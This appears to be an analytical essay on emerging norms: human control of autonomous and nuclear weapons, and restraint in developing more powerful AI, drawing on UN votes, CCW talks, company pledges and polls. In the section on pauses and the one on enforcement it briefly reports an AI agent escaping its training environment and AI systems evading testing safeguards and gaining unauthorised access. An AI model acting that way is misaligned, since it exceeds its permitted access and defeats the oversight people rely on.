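Governments are already debating two limits on military AI. One would keep people in control of the force used by autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. The other would leave any decision to use nuclear weapons to people. Many states support the first limit, but few of those that build autonomous weapons do. The second has received fewer votes, but more of the key governments have endorsed it.

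### Versions of human control

Most governments say that people should control autonomous weapons, but they mean different things by it. Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control", which requires someone to understand the weapon, the target and the surroundings well enough to judge an attack. A 2012 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might satisfy that by approving a weapon's mission in advance. Türkiye asked for an even looser standard, "appropriate human involvement", in a Security Council debate transcribed in the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025).

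Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. China supports a ban in principle, but in 2018 it defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that they must, among other things, be impossible to stop once started. A ban using that definition would forbid very little, because few armies would want such a weapon.

Almost no government says in public that machines should kill without human responsibility. The open dispute is over whether rules should be binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

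### Four years of votes

The UN General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes on each draft resolution before the full Assembly does. The table shows the committee's votes.

| Year | Yes | No | Abstained | Voting no | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on states' views |
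| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations on an instrument |

The totals appear in WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*, in Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and in Løvold's article.

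Mixing vote counts from the First Committee and the full General Assembly can create a false trend. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that yes votes in the full Assembly rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024. In the First Committee, they fell from 164 to 161 over the same period. Attendance explains much of the difference. Botswana, Grenada and three other states voted yes only when the 2024 resolution reached the full Assembly.

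In 2023 states asked for a report, and in 2026 almost as many asked for negotiations. This suggests that the norm gained ground even though the number of yes votes barely changed. But voting yes takes little effort. The 2024 resolution called for consultations in New York, and Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries came to the first meeting the following May, so at least 70 of the states that had voted for the consultations did not attend.

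The 163 states that voted yes in 2026 are 84% of the UN's members, far more than Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third. Support is lower among critical states, which here means those that build the weapons. There is no official list, but ten plausible candidates are the United States, Russia, China, Israel, India, Türkiye, Ukraine, Britain, France and South Korea. In December 2024 the United States, Britain, France and South Korea voted yes and Russia voted no. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists the other five among the 15 states that abstained. The resolution had the support of 86% of all members but only 40% of these producers. Since then the United States has switched from yes to no, and Israel from abstaining to no.

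Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained in 2024, the year before all four announced that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Fear of Russia probably weakened their support for both norms. Researchers who follow a norm of restraint should therefore check who abstains as well as who votes no.

### Talks in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Unlike an Assembly vote, which shows what the majority wants, a CCW text therefore shows roughly what the least willing party, for this norm usually a producer, will accept.

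The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that in November 2023 they agreed to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". On 5 September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

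The decisive meeting was the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November 2026. Peru's ambassador had proposed that states negotiate a protocol by 2028. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 on Saturday, a new draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the draft contained neither. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

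This is progress compared with the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself. It falls short of the UN Secretary-General's October 2023 call for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, since they have not begun to negotiate one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners called it watered down. The new wording is a small advance, and it leaves the United States and Russia free to refuse any binding rule.

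States can obstruct talks for reasons unrelated to the norm. Russia also blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights, according to Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. A researcher who coded that as opposition to human control would be misclassifying a procedural dispute.

Supporters of a treaty may now leave the CCW, as supporters of the land-mine ban left consensus talks in the 1990s. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do so. Signatures could then rise quickly without any change among the main producers. The countries that led the push for negotiations in 2026 were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, none of which is among the ten producers above. Researchers would learn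 more from a producer changing sides, as Britain and France did over land mines, than from another fifty signatures from states without autonomous weapons.

### Declarations outside the UN

Governments have also signed voluntary declarations at summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number, without China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The text and the participants changed each time, so the totals are not strictly comparable. Still, support should grow during a norm cascade, and these declarations lost two leading military powers, first China and then the United States.

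The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration asks governments to train operators, test their systems and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. A state can do all of this and still let a weapon choose its own targets, so an endorsement is evidence that the state supports careful use but only weak evidence that it supports human control.

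### Use, procurement and official descriptions

Reports differ on how widely armies already use autonomous weapons. AFP writes that countries are using weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. The Associated Press reports that, according to activists, such drones have struck in select instances but have not been widely rolled out. Both accounts could be true if many armies have the weapons but rarely let them operate without a person. The extent of use also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Counting the Harpy would put the first violations decades before anyone proposed the norm.

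Counting drone strikes would be a worse error, because people steer many military drones by remote control. Deen discusses the talks alongside drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan, including one that a Sudanese official said had killed more than 150 people, but does not report that software chose the targets. Wreckage and video seldom show whether a person or a program chose the target, so researchers cannot calculate a compliance rate for this norm.

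The best-known allegation comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that weapons including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had attacked retreating fighters there the year before, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the Kargu-2 needs an operator to attack. The denial suggests that the company expected its audience to disapprove, although it also had customers to reassure.

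Procurement is easier to observe. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and officials said that the directive on human judgement would still apply. American officials openly buy autonomous systems while insisting that people stay responsible, which is how a government behaves when it recognises a norm but interprets it loosely. More recent official language is about effectiveness. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Deen quotes, called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation".

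### Bode and Huelss on norms made by practice

Most research on norms looks for them in public argument and law. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that this misses a second source, which Dal Mastio and Panizza summarise as the way armed forces develop, test and deploy weapons. Bode and Huelss call norms that emerge this way procedural norms. These norms may contradict a society's fundamental commitments and still come to dominate, because they shape what the people doing the work consider appropriate.

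Engineers automate one task, such as tracking incoming missiles, because software does it faster. The armed forces then write procedures around the machine, and operators learn to supervise it instead of choosing targets themselves. The next design team treats that degree of supervision as normal and automates a little more, without anyone having to argue that machines should decide whom to kill. By the time diplomats define human control, the armed forces have a working standard, and governments have a reason to prefer a definition that their existing weapons meet.

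Air defence, which Bode later studied with Tom Watts, is the clearest example. Patriot missile batteries have an automated mode in which they engage targets unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Armies kept the systems and their automated modes. If they had treated close human control as a requirement, the deaths should have led them to question those modes more fundamentally.

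The argument explains how governments can vote for human control at the UN while their own operators have less and less of it. But it risks being circular, since researchers who count whatever armies do as a norm will find a norm behind every purchase. To show that a practice is more than a habit, they would need evidence such as training manuals that tell operators to trust the machine, or officers who face criticism for overriding it. Without such evidence, wide use of automation may show only that it is useful.

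On balance, the norm of human control over autonomous weapons is still at the emergence stage among the states that build them, although its support elsewhere resembles a cascade. The American change of vote, the CCW outcome and the shrinking list of REAIM signatories suggest that it has lost support among major producers since 2024. Every CCW party did accept the September text, and even reluctant governments describe their weapons as being under human control, but these facts support a weaker norm, that some person must remain responsible. This weaker norm is probably in a cascade, though it would restrain armies much less.

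### Who decides on a nuclear launch

The nuclear norm also has a narrow wording, under which a person must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a broad one, which extends human control to the systems that detect an attack, assess it and carry orders. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which goes well beyond the final order.

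In May 2024 an American official publicly urged Russia and China to make a similar commitment. That November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This sequence looks like the social pressure that drives a norm cascade, though China may equally have agreed because it wanted a friendly result from the summit. The two leaders jointly affirmed only that narrow wording, without a treaty or verification.

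By the end of 2024, four of the nine nuclear-armed states had endorsed at least the narrow norm in a joint statement. These four hold about half of the world's nuclear warheads. Russia, which holds most of the rest, had not joined them. In December 2024 the US Congress wrote into a defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that human action is required to execute a president's nuclear decision. This is implementation in national law, although Congress phrased it as a statement of policy.

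In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against. The resolution received 41 fewer votes in favour than that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, but this does not by itself show that the nuclear norm is weaker. The nuclear resolution concerned whole command systems, which nuclear-armed states are modernising, so a government can vote against it and still hold that only a president may order a launch.

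The record of declarations is also easy to misread. The first version of the American political declaration, in February 2023, contained the promise about nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November omitted it. The Lima statement a year later suggests that Washington had removed the promise from a document meant for a wide range of signatories without abandoning the policy, although the deletion alone looks like a retreat.

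No government is known to have let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The nearest case is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, it would have passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker, so people would still have had to act. The Soviet Union had a strong motive to automate the decision, since it feared a strike that left nobody to give the order. Its restraint is therefore better evidence of a norm than that of a state with no such fear. But fear of an accidental war is enough to explain that restraint, and rulers seldom want to give up control of their most powerful weapons.

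The narrow norm is best placed late in the emergence stage. Compliance is nearly perfect and no government argues for automated launch, which could justify a later stage, but self-interest explains both, and Russia's position is too important to leave out. A Russian pledge would be good evidence of a cascade, as would a state being condemned by its own allies for automating its launch decision. The broad norm is at an earlier stage, since the two largest nuclear powers voted against the Assembly's text. The difference in wording matters in practice because a president who has ten minutes to act on a warning that software has detected, assessed and summarised would satisfy the narrow norm by giving the order in person.

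## Restraint in developing more powerful AI

Besides limits on how armed forces use AI, people also debate whether companies should hold back from making it more capable. Until 2026, most of those calling for such restraint were researchers and campaigners. By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had joined them, but no law in the United States or China yet limited how capable a model could be.

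### Three candidate norms

Supporters of restraint want at least three different things. One concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Another concerns AI that helps build its own successors, which could make progress too fast for people to follow.

| Candidate norm | Whom it would bind | What would count as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until it is shown to be safe | Every developer, and governments that fund or host one | Training such a system before scientists agree that people can control it |
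| A slower pace for AI that builds AI | The few companies whose models do much of their research | Using a new model to build the next one before an agreed wait is over |
| No release or training without outside testing | Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time | Releasing a model that no independent tester has examined, or starting a large training run before outsiders have checked the safeguards |

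Someone can accept one of these norms and reject another. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wants outside testing and a slower pace, but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A researcher who coded him simply as a supporter of AI restraint would miss his opposition to a general halt.

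The norms also differ in how easily anyone could identify a violator, which is Jurkovich's test for a norm. Outside testing does best, because either an independent tester examined the model or none did. Superintelligence does worst, because nobody has agreed where it begins. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

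perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the words that actually come next, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that passed it. Until somebody fills these gaps, no company can break the rule, and Jurkovich would class it as a principle.

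### Whom to count

The life-cycle model was built around states, but companies decide which AI systems to train and when. Governments matter mainly because they can force a company to stop. Researchers therefore need to count developers and governments separately, since a declaration may have many signatories from one group and hardly any from the other.

The United States and China are critical states because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. If every other government banned superintelligence, work on it would barely slow down. Dozens of states without a frontier developer could adopt an AI restraint norm and push the number of adopters past the one-third threshold without giving up anything themselves. Britain, France and Canada are intermediate cases because they are home to Google DeepMind, Mistral AI and Cohere, respectively.

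Some companies are critical in the same way. A slowdown by the others does little good if one leading developer keeps going, so researchers should pay more attention to the last company holding out than to the first few that join.

### Declarations, bills and laws

Most government commitments so far concern outside testing. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The next day, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) put the number of countries at 21.

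On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its wording on testing is weaker than the September text's. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut down their models, including during training. That ability is useful, but the signatories did not set a point at which a developer must use it. The weaker wording may simply be what companies were willing to sign. Because the two texts had different signatories, it does not show that the September leaders had changed their minds.

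Even the number of signatories depends on which list a researcher uses. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* ("some countries and technology companies sign a declaration on AI safety"). Combining the September and November lists gives at least 24 governments, about one in eight UN members. Neither the United States nor China is among them, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions. Google and Meta also did not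 sign.

Later that month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot force states to act, but researchers can check at his deadline whether they have developed the framework.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" (webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*), but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord therefore counts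 slightly in favour of outside testing and against a slower pace. Amodei also credits the accord with recommending that companies admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees.

Members of Congress have proposed going further. In early December 2026, the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Only the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, proposes hazard levels for AI modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs, with independent examiners stationed inside companies.

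The EU AI Act, already in force, is the closest thing to a binding rule on restraint. Since August 2025, developers of the largest general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Act also covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. But it doesn't limit how capable a model can be, and its duties mostly concern models on the European market, so they may not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

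Since 2023, China has required security assessments before companies can offer many generative AI services to the public. This requirement resembles the outside-testing norm in form, but the assessments deal largely with content, including political content, and the rules exempt research that does not provide services to the public. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These would restrict which foreigners can get a technology but would not stop Chinese companies from developing it. American limits on selling chips to China are similar. They slow AI development abroad, but a government can impose them either to slow an AI race or to win it.

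The clearest formal sign of progress would be an American or Chinese law that stops developers from training or releasing a model until an outsider approves. A joint statement in which the two governments accepted a specific limit would be weaker but still important. So far they have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauds this, but it limits neither side. The 2027 G20 summit will be another opportunity for progress, because Britain wants to raise international AI norms there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

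A federal law that overrode state AI rules without replacing them could be a sign of retreat. Congress attempted this in 2025, and Amodei publicly opposed it. Missing the Secretary-General's deadline for a text would be weaker evidence, since UN negotiations often run late for other reasons.

### From open letters to company chiefs

The group of people calling for restraint has changed over time. In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and no leading developer did. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. That deadline is now weeks away, and no agreement appears close. The month after that call, a statement sought a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus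 that it could be done safely. Its signatories ranged from leading AI researchers to the conservative activist Steve Bannon, and Simmons and Jo associate this kind of variety with robust norms. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That month the heads of three rival AI companies, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body, but not on the US government's role.

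In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction. On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to develop the next one. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed their limits, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The principle of keeping humans in control is so broad that a developer could endorse it without slowing down.

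This sequence fits the emergence stage, since advocates have won over companies that would bear some of the burden. But the new supporters still have to argue for a slower pace, as Amodei's second essay does in more than 4,000 words. If developers took the norm for granted, a company chief would only need to point out that a rival had skipped its waiting period.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and smaller ones cannot. His objection is partly about scope, since he argues that the plan would not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. If he still objected after Congress exempted those models, that would be clearer evidence that he rejects the norm itself. His reply is also modest evidence of emergence, because officials rarely attack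 a proposal they expect to fail.

Commercial interest could also lead company chiefs to call for slower AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he called for a slower one. A slowdown could help a leading company keep its advantage or a trailing one catch up, so support from both Anthropic and its rivals does not rule out self-interest. A company would give more convincing evidence by continuing to support the same rule after its market position changed, or by accepting a version written by others. If company chiefs stopped mentioning a slower pace once they faced a specific bill, that would suggest their earlier support was mostly for show.

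### Pauses and delays

OpenAI has paused work twice. According to Axios, in August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI says this second pause came "at a real competitive cost".

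No shared rule required either pause. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when the problem counted as fixed, and the September pause followed an accident at the company. A chemical company that cared only about its own plant would also shut it down after a leak. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a short time, but they are weak evidence that it felt bound by what others expected.

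Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence. It postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, not to any particular incident. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before the announcement, raising $81 billion, so it had new investors to satisfy. But Anthropic set the standard itself and will decide whether it has met it.

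Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. If each model has to wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait up to six and a 90-day wait up to four.

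A short wait does little to slow AI development while people still do much of the work. If a generation takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to that time, compared with 50% for a 90-day wait. The shorter wait would matter mainly if AI could build its successor within weeks, which Amodei says current models cannot do on their own. Waiting 14 days is a modest sacrifice today, but it establishes a practice that Anthropic could extend.

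The best evidence from conduct would be a developer stopping while it was ahead, without having had an accident, because of a rule it had not written. A developer pausing after a rival's accident would also be informative, because its own systems would have given it no immediate reason to stop. Anthropic's decision in January 2027 will be an early test. The practice will have weakened if Anthropic starts training without explaining how its safety has improved, or drops the 14-day wait when a competitor releases a better model.

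Researchers should also be wary when a company presents a delay in training as caution, because the real cause may be a shortage of chips or electricity, or a failed experiment. Internal schedules from before the announcement would help to distinguish restraint from these other causes, as would knowing how the company used the idle computers. If it moved them to another project aimed at the same capabilities, it has hardly slowed down.

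### How developers explain going on

Developers who keep building more capable models usually cite their rivals. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and adds that AI has great benefits and can be built safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and mention countries' growing stake in the most capable systems. They argue that shared rules are needed so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

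Citing a rival accepts part of the norm, because it implies that the developer would go more slowly if others did too. A simple model shows when this would be true. Suppose a company gains G if it and its rival both hold back, loses L if it holds back alone, and gets nothing either way if it carries on. If p is the chance that the rival also holds back, the company should do so only if

p > L / (G + L)

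If falling behind would hurt a company three times as much as shared restraint would help it, holding back makes sense only if the company is more than 75% confident that its rival will do the same. A company that sincerely wants restraint but is only 50% confident will therefore behave like one that is indifferent to it. To distinguish them, researchers can look for an offer to stop on stated conditions and check whether the company stops if those conditions are met.

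In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons for building superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop" anyone from creating it, a claim The Independent put in its headline, *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. They also raised the idea of limiting how fast frontier capability grows each year, but no developer went on to adopt such a limit. In 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI now presents never building it as an acceptable option, which is a considerable change. But the 2023 proposal led to nothing, which is a reason not to treat a similar one in 2026 as a turning point.

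Others deny the danger, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long dismissed fears that AI will take control from people. Someone who denies the danger may still agree that developers should not build dangerous systems, so denial is weaker evidence against the norm than open rejection. The White House comes closer to rejecting binding restraint. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented working with AI companies as better than regulating them.

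The norm would be getting stronger if a developer that skipped outside testing felt obliged to claim an emergency or insist that its model was too weak to need testing. It would be getting weaker if companies openly claimed a right to train anything without consulting anyone, especially companies that had previously promised restraint. Vague references to China are harder to interpret, because a company may sincerely fear a Chinese lead or may have found an argument that persuades policymakers in Washington. One check is whether the company also supports talks with China, as Amodei does.

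### Whether breaking a pledge has a price

Developers have been able to break promises without much consequence. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. They also promised to be open about their safety work. In an August 2025 letter, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was meeting them. The letter shows that some legislators treated the pledge as binding, but no government imposed a penalty.

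The newer declarations have the same weakness. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. In their September call, the leaders complained that AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, but did not name any developer. Criticism that does not name the violator is a mild reaction, even from heads of government.

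Amodei describes how recruitment can reward responsible practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This resembles the socialisation that drives a norm cascade, except that employees, rather than other governments, apply the pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the possibility that candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

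A fine under the EU AI Act for skipping required safety work would be the first sign of real enforcement. If a large customer cancelled a contract because a developer had broken a voluntary pledge, that would be even better evidence of a norm, since no law would have required it. If companies instead abandoned their pledges and neither staff nor governments complained, the pledges would have lost most of their meaning. Researchers need to separate such reactions from ordinary disputes, such as a fine over privacy or copyright, or a customer leaving for a cheaper competitor.

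### Public opinion in 2026

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These questions measure worry, but people can worry without expecting any particular company to stop. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, came closer to measuring support for the first candidate norm. It found that 64% of Americans thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. Unlike the experiments on nuclear weapons, however, the survey did not test whether people would accept a sacrifice.

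A better poll would tell some respondents that waiting would delay new medicines, and others that China might take the lead. If both groups still supported restraint, politicians would have more reason to fear voters who wanted a slower pace. Support would look less secure if one American party turned against restraint, because a law would then depend on who won the next election. Pollsters should also ask why people want AI to slow down. Someone who fears losing a job or paying more for electricity near a data centre may say AI is moving too fast but have no view on superintelligence.

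Opinion also varies between countries. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. American polls are therefore weak evidence of public pressure on the Chinese government, which also does not face competitive elections.

### What nobody outside can observe

Outsiders often cannot see a company train a powerful model, and the company can use it only for its own research without releasing it. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Public releases alone would not have revealed this. Governments could also run secret programmes. The norm on AI that builds AI is especially hard to monitor because a violation would take place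 entirely inside a company.

A lack of reported violations is weak evidence of compliance if outsiders would probably miss a violation. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is conducting a forbidden training run, and that outsiders would discover such a run 30% of the time. If nobody reports one, the probability that it exists falls only to 41%. If inspectors would discover it 90% of the time and still report nothing, the probability falls to 9%.

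Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could track chip sales, power use and construction. They would still need access to computer records, because a data centre looks similar from outside whether it is training a model or serving customers. Embedded evaluators could inspect the records and interview staff. Anthropic has begun working with some, but this won't reassure it about a Chinese competitor unless that competitor admits evaluators too.

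Verification would also change behaviour. In the model above, a company that needs 75% confidence in its rival will not stop because of a promise it half believes, but it might if inspectors could confirm compliance. Agreement on inspection would therefore be a sign that the norm was advancing, even before any developer slowed down. Inspection would become less effective if researchers found ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, because smaller training runs are easier to hide.

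### Three readings of the record

On one reading, no AI restraint norm exists yet. The developers set their own thresholds, judge their own compliance and keep building. The two critical governments have accepted no limit. Similar talk in 2023 changed little, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to race. On this reading, company leaders have adopted the language of restraint because it appeals to their staff, the public and legislators who might otherwise write stricter rules.

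Some evidence suggests that a norm of restraint has reached the emergence stage. Its advocates now include people who run the companies it would bind, and at least 24 governments support some form of independent testing. Developers feel they have to explain why they continue, and Anthropic has accepted a delay without an accident to force it. The commitments are small, as sceptics say, and unevenly kept, but that is normal at this stage.

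One argument that a tipping point is near is that the usual arithmetic does not apply when perhaps half a dozen companies and two governments matter most. The norm could spread from a minority of them to nearly all of them very quickly. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for some kind of regulation or shared limit at the end of November 2026. A single American law would bind all four companies, and most of the public might welcome it. The weak point is China, because there is no sign yet that Chinese developers or their government would follow an American example. American companies that obeyed a new law would also be responding to their own government rather than following others' example.

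Emergence fits best overall, but the three norms have not advanced equally. Outside testing is late in that stage, with support from governments and companies and some binding rules in Europe. A slower pace for AI that builds AI is early in the stage, since its main support among developers dates from 2026 and only Anthropic has set itself a number of days. Many scientists and members of the public support a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. No leading developer has accepted such a ban in a form that anyone could check, though OpenAI's statement has come closest.

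### The case against restraint

Some people accept that such a norm may be emerging but think it would do harm. If Sacks is right about the costs, the rules would entrench the companies that asked for them. VandeHei and Allen report the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them. Both points may be true, in which case a rule that covered small models would strain their developers most, and exempting those models would leave some dangers unaddressed.

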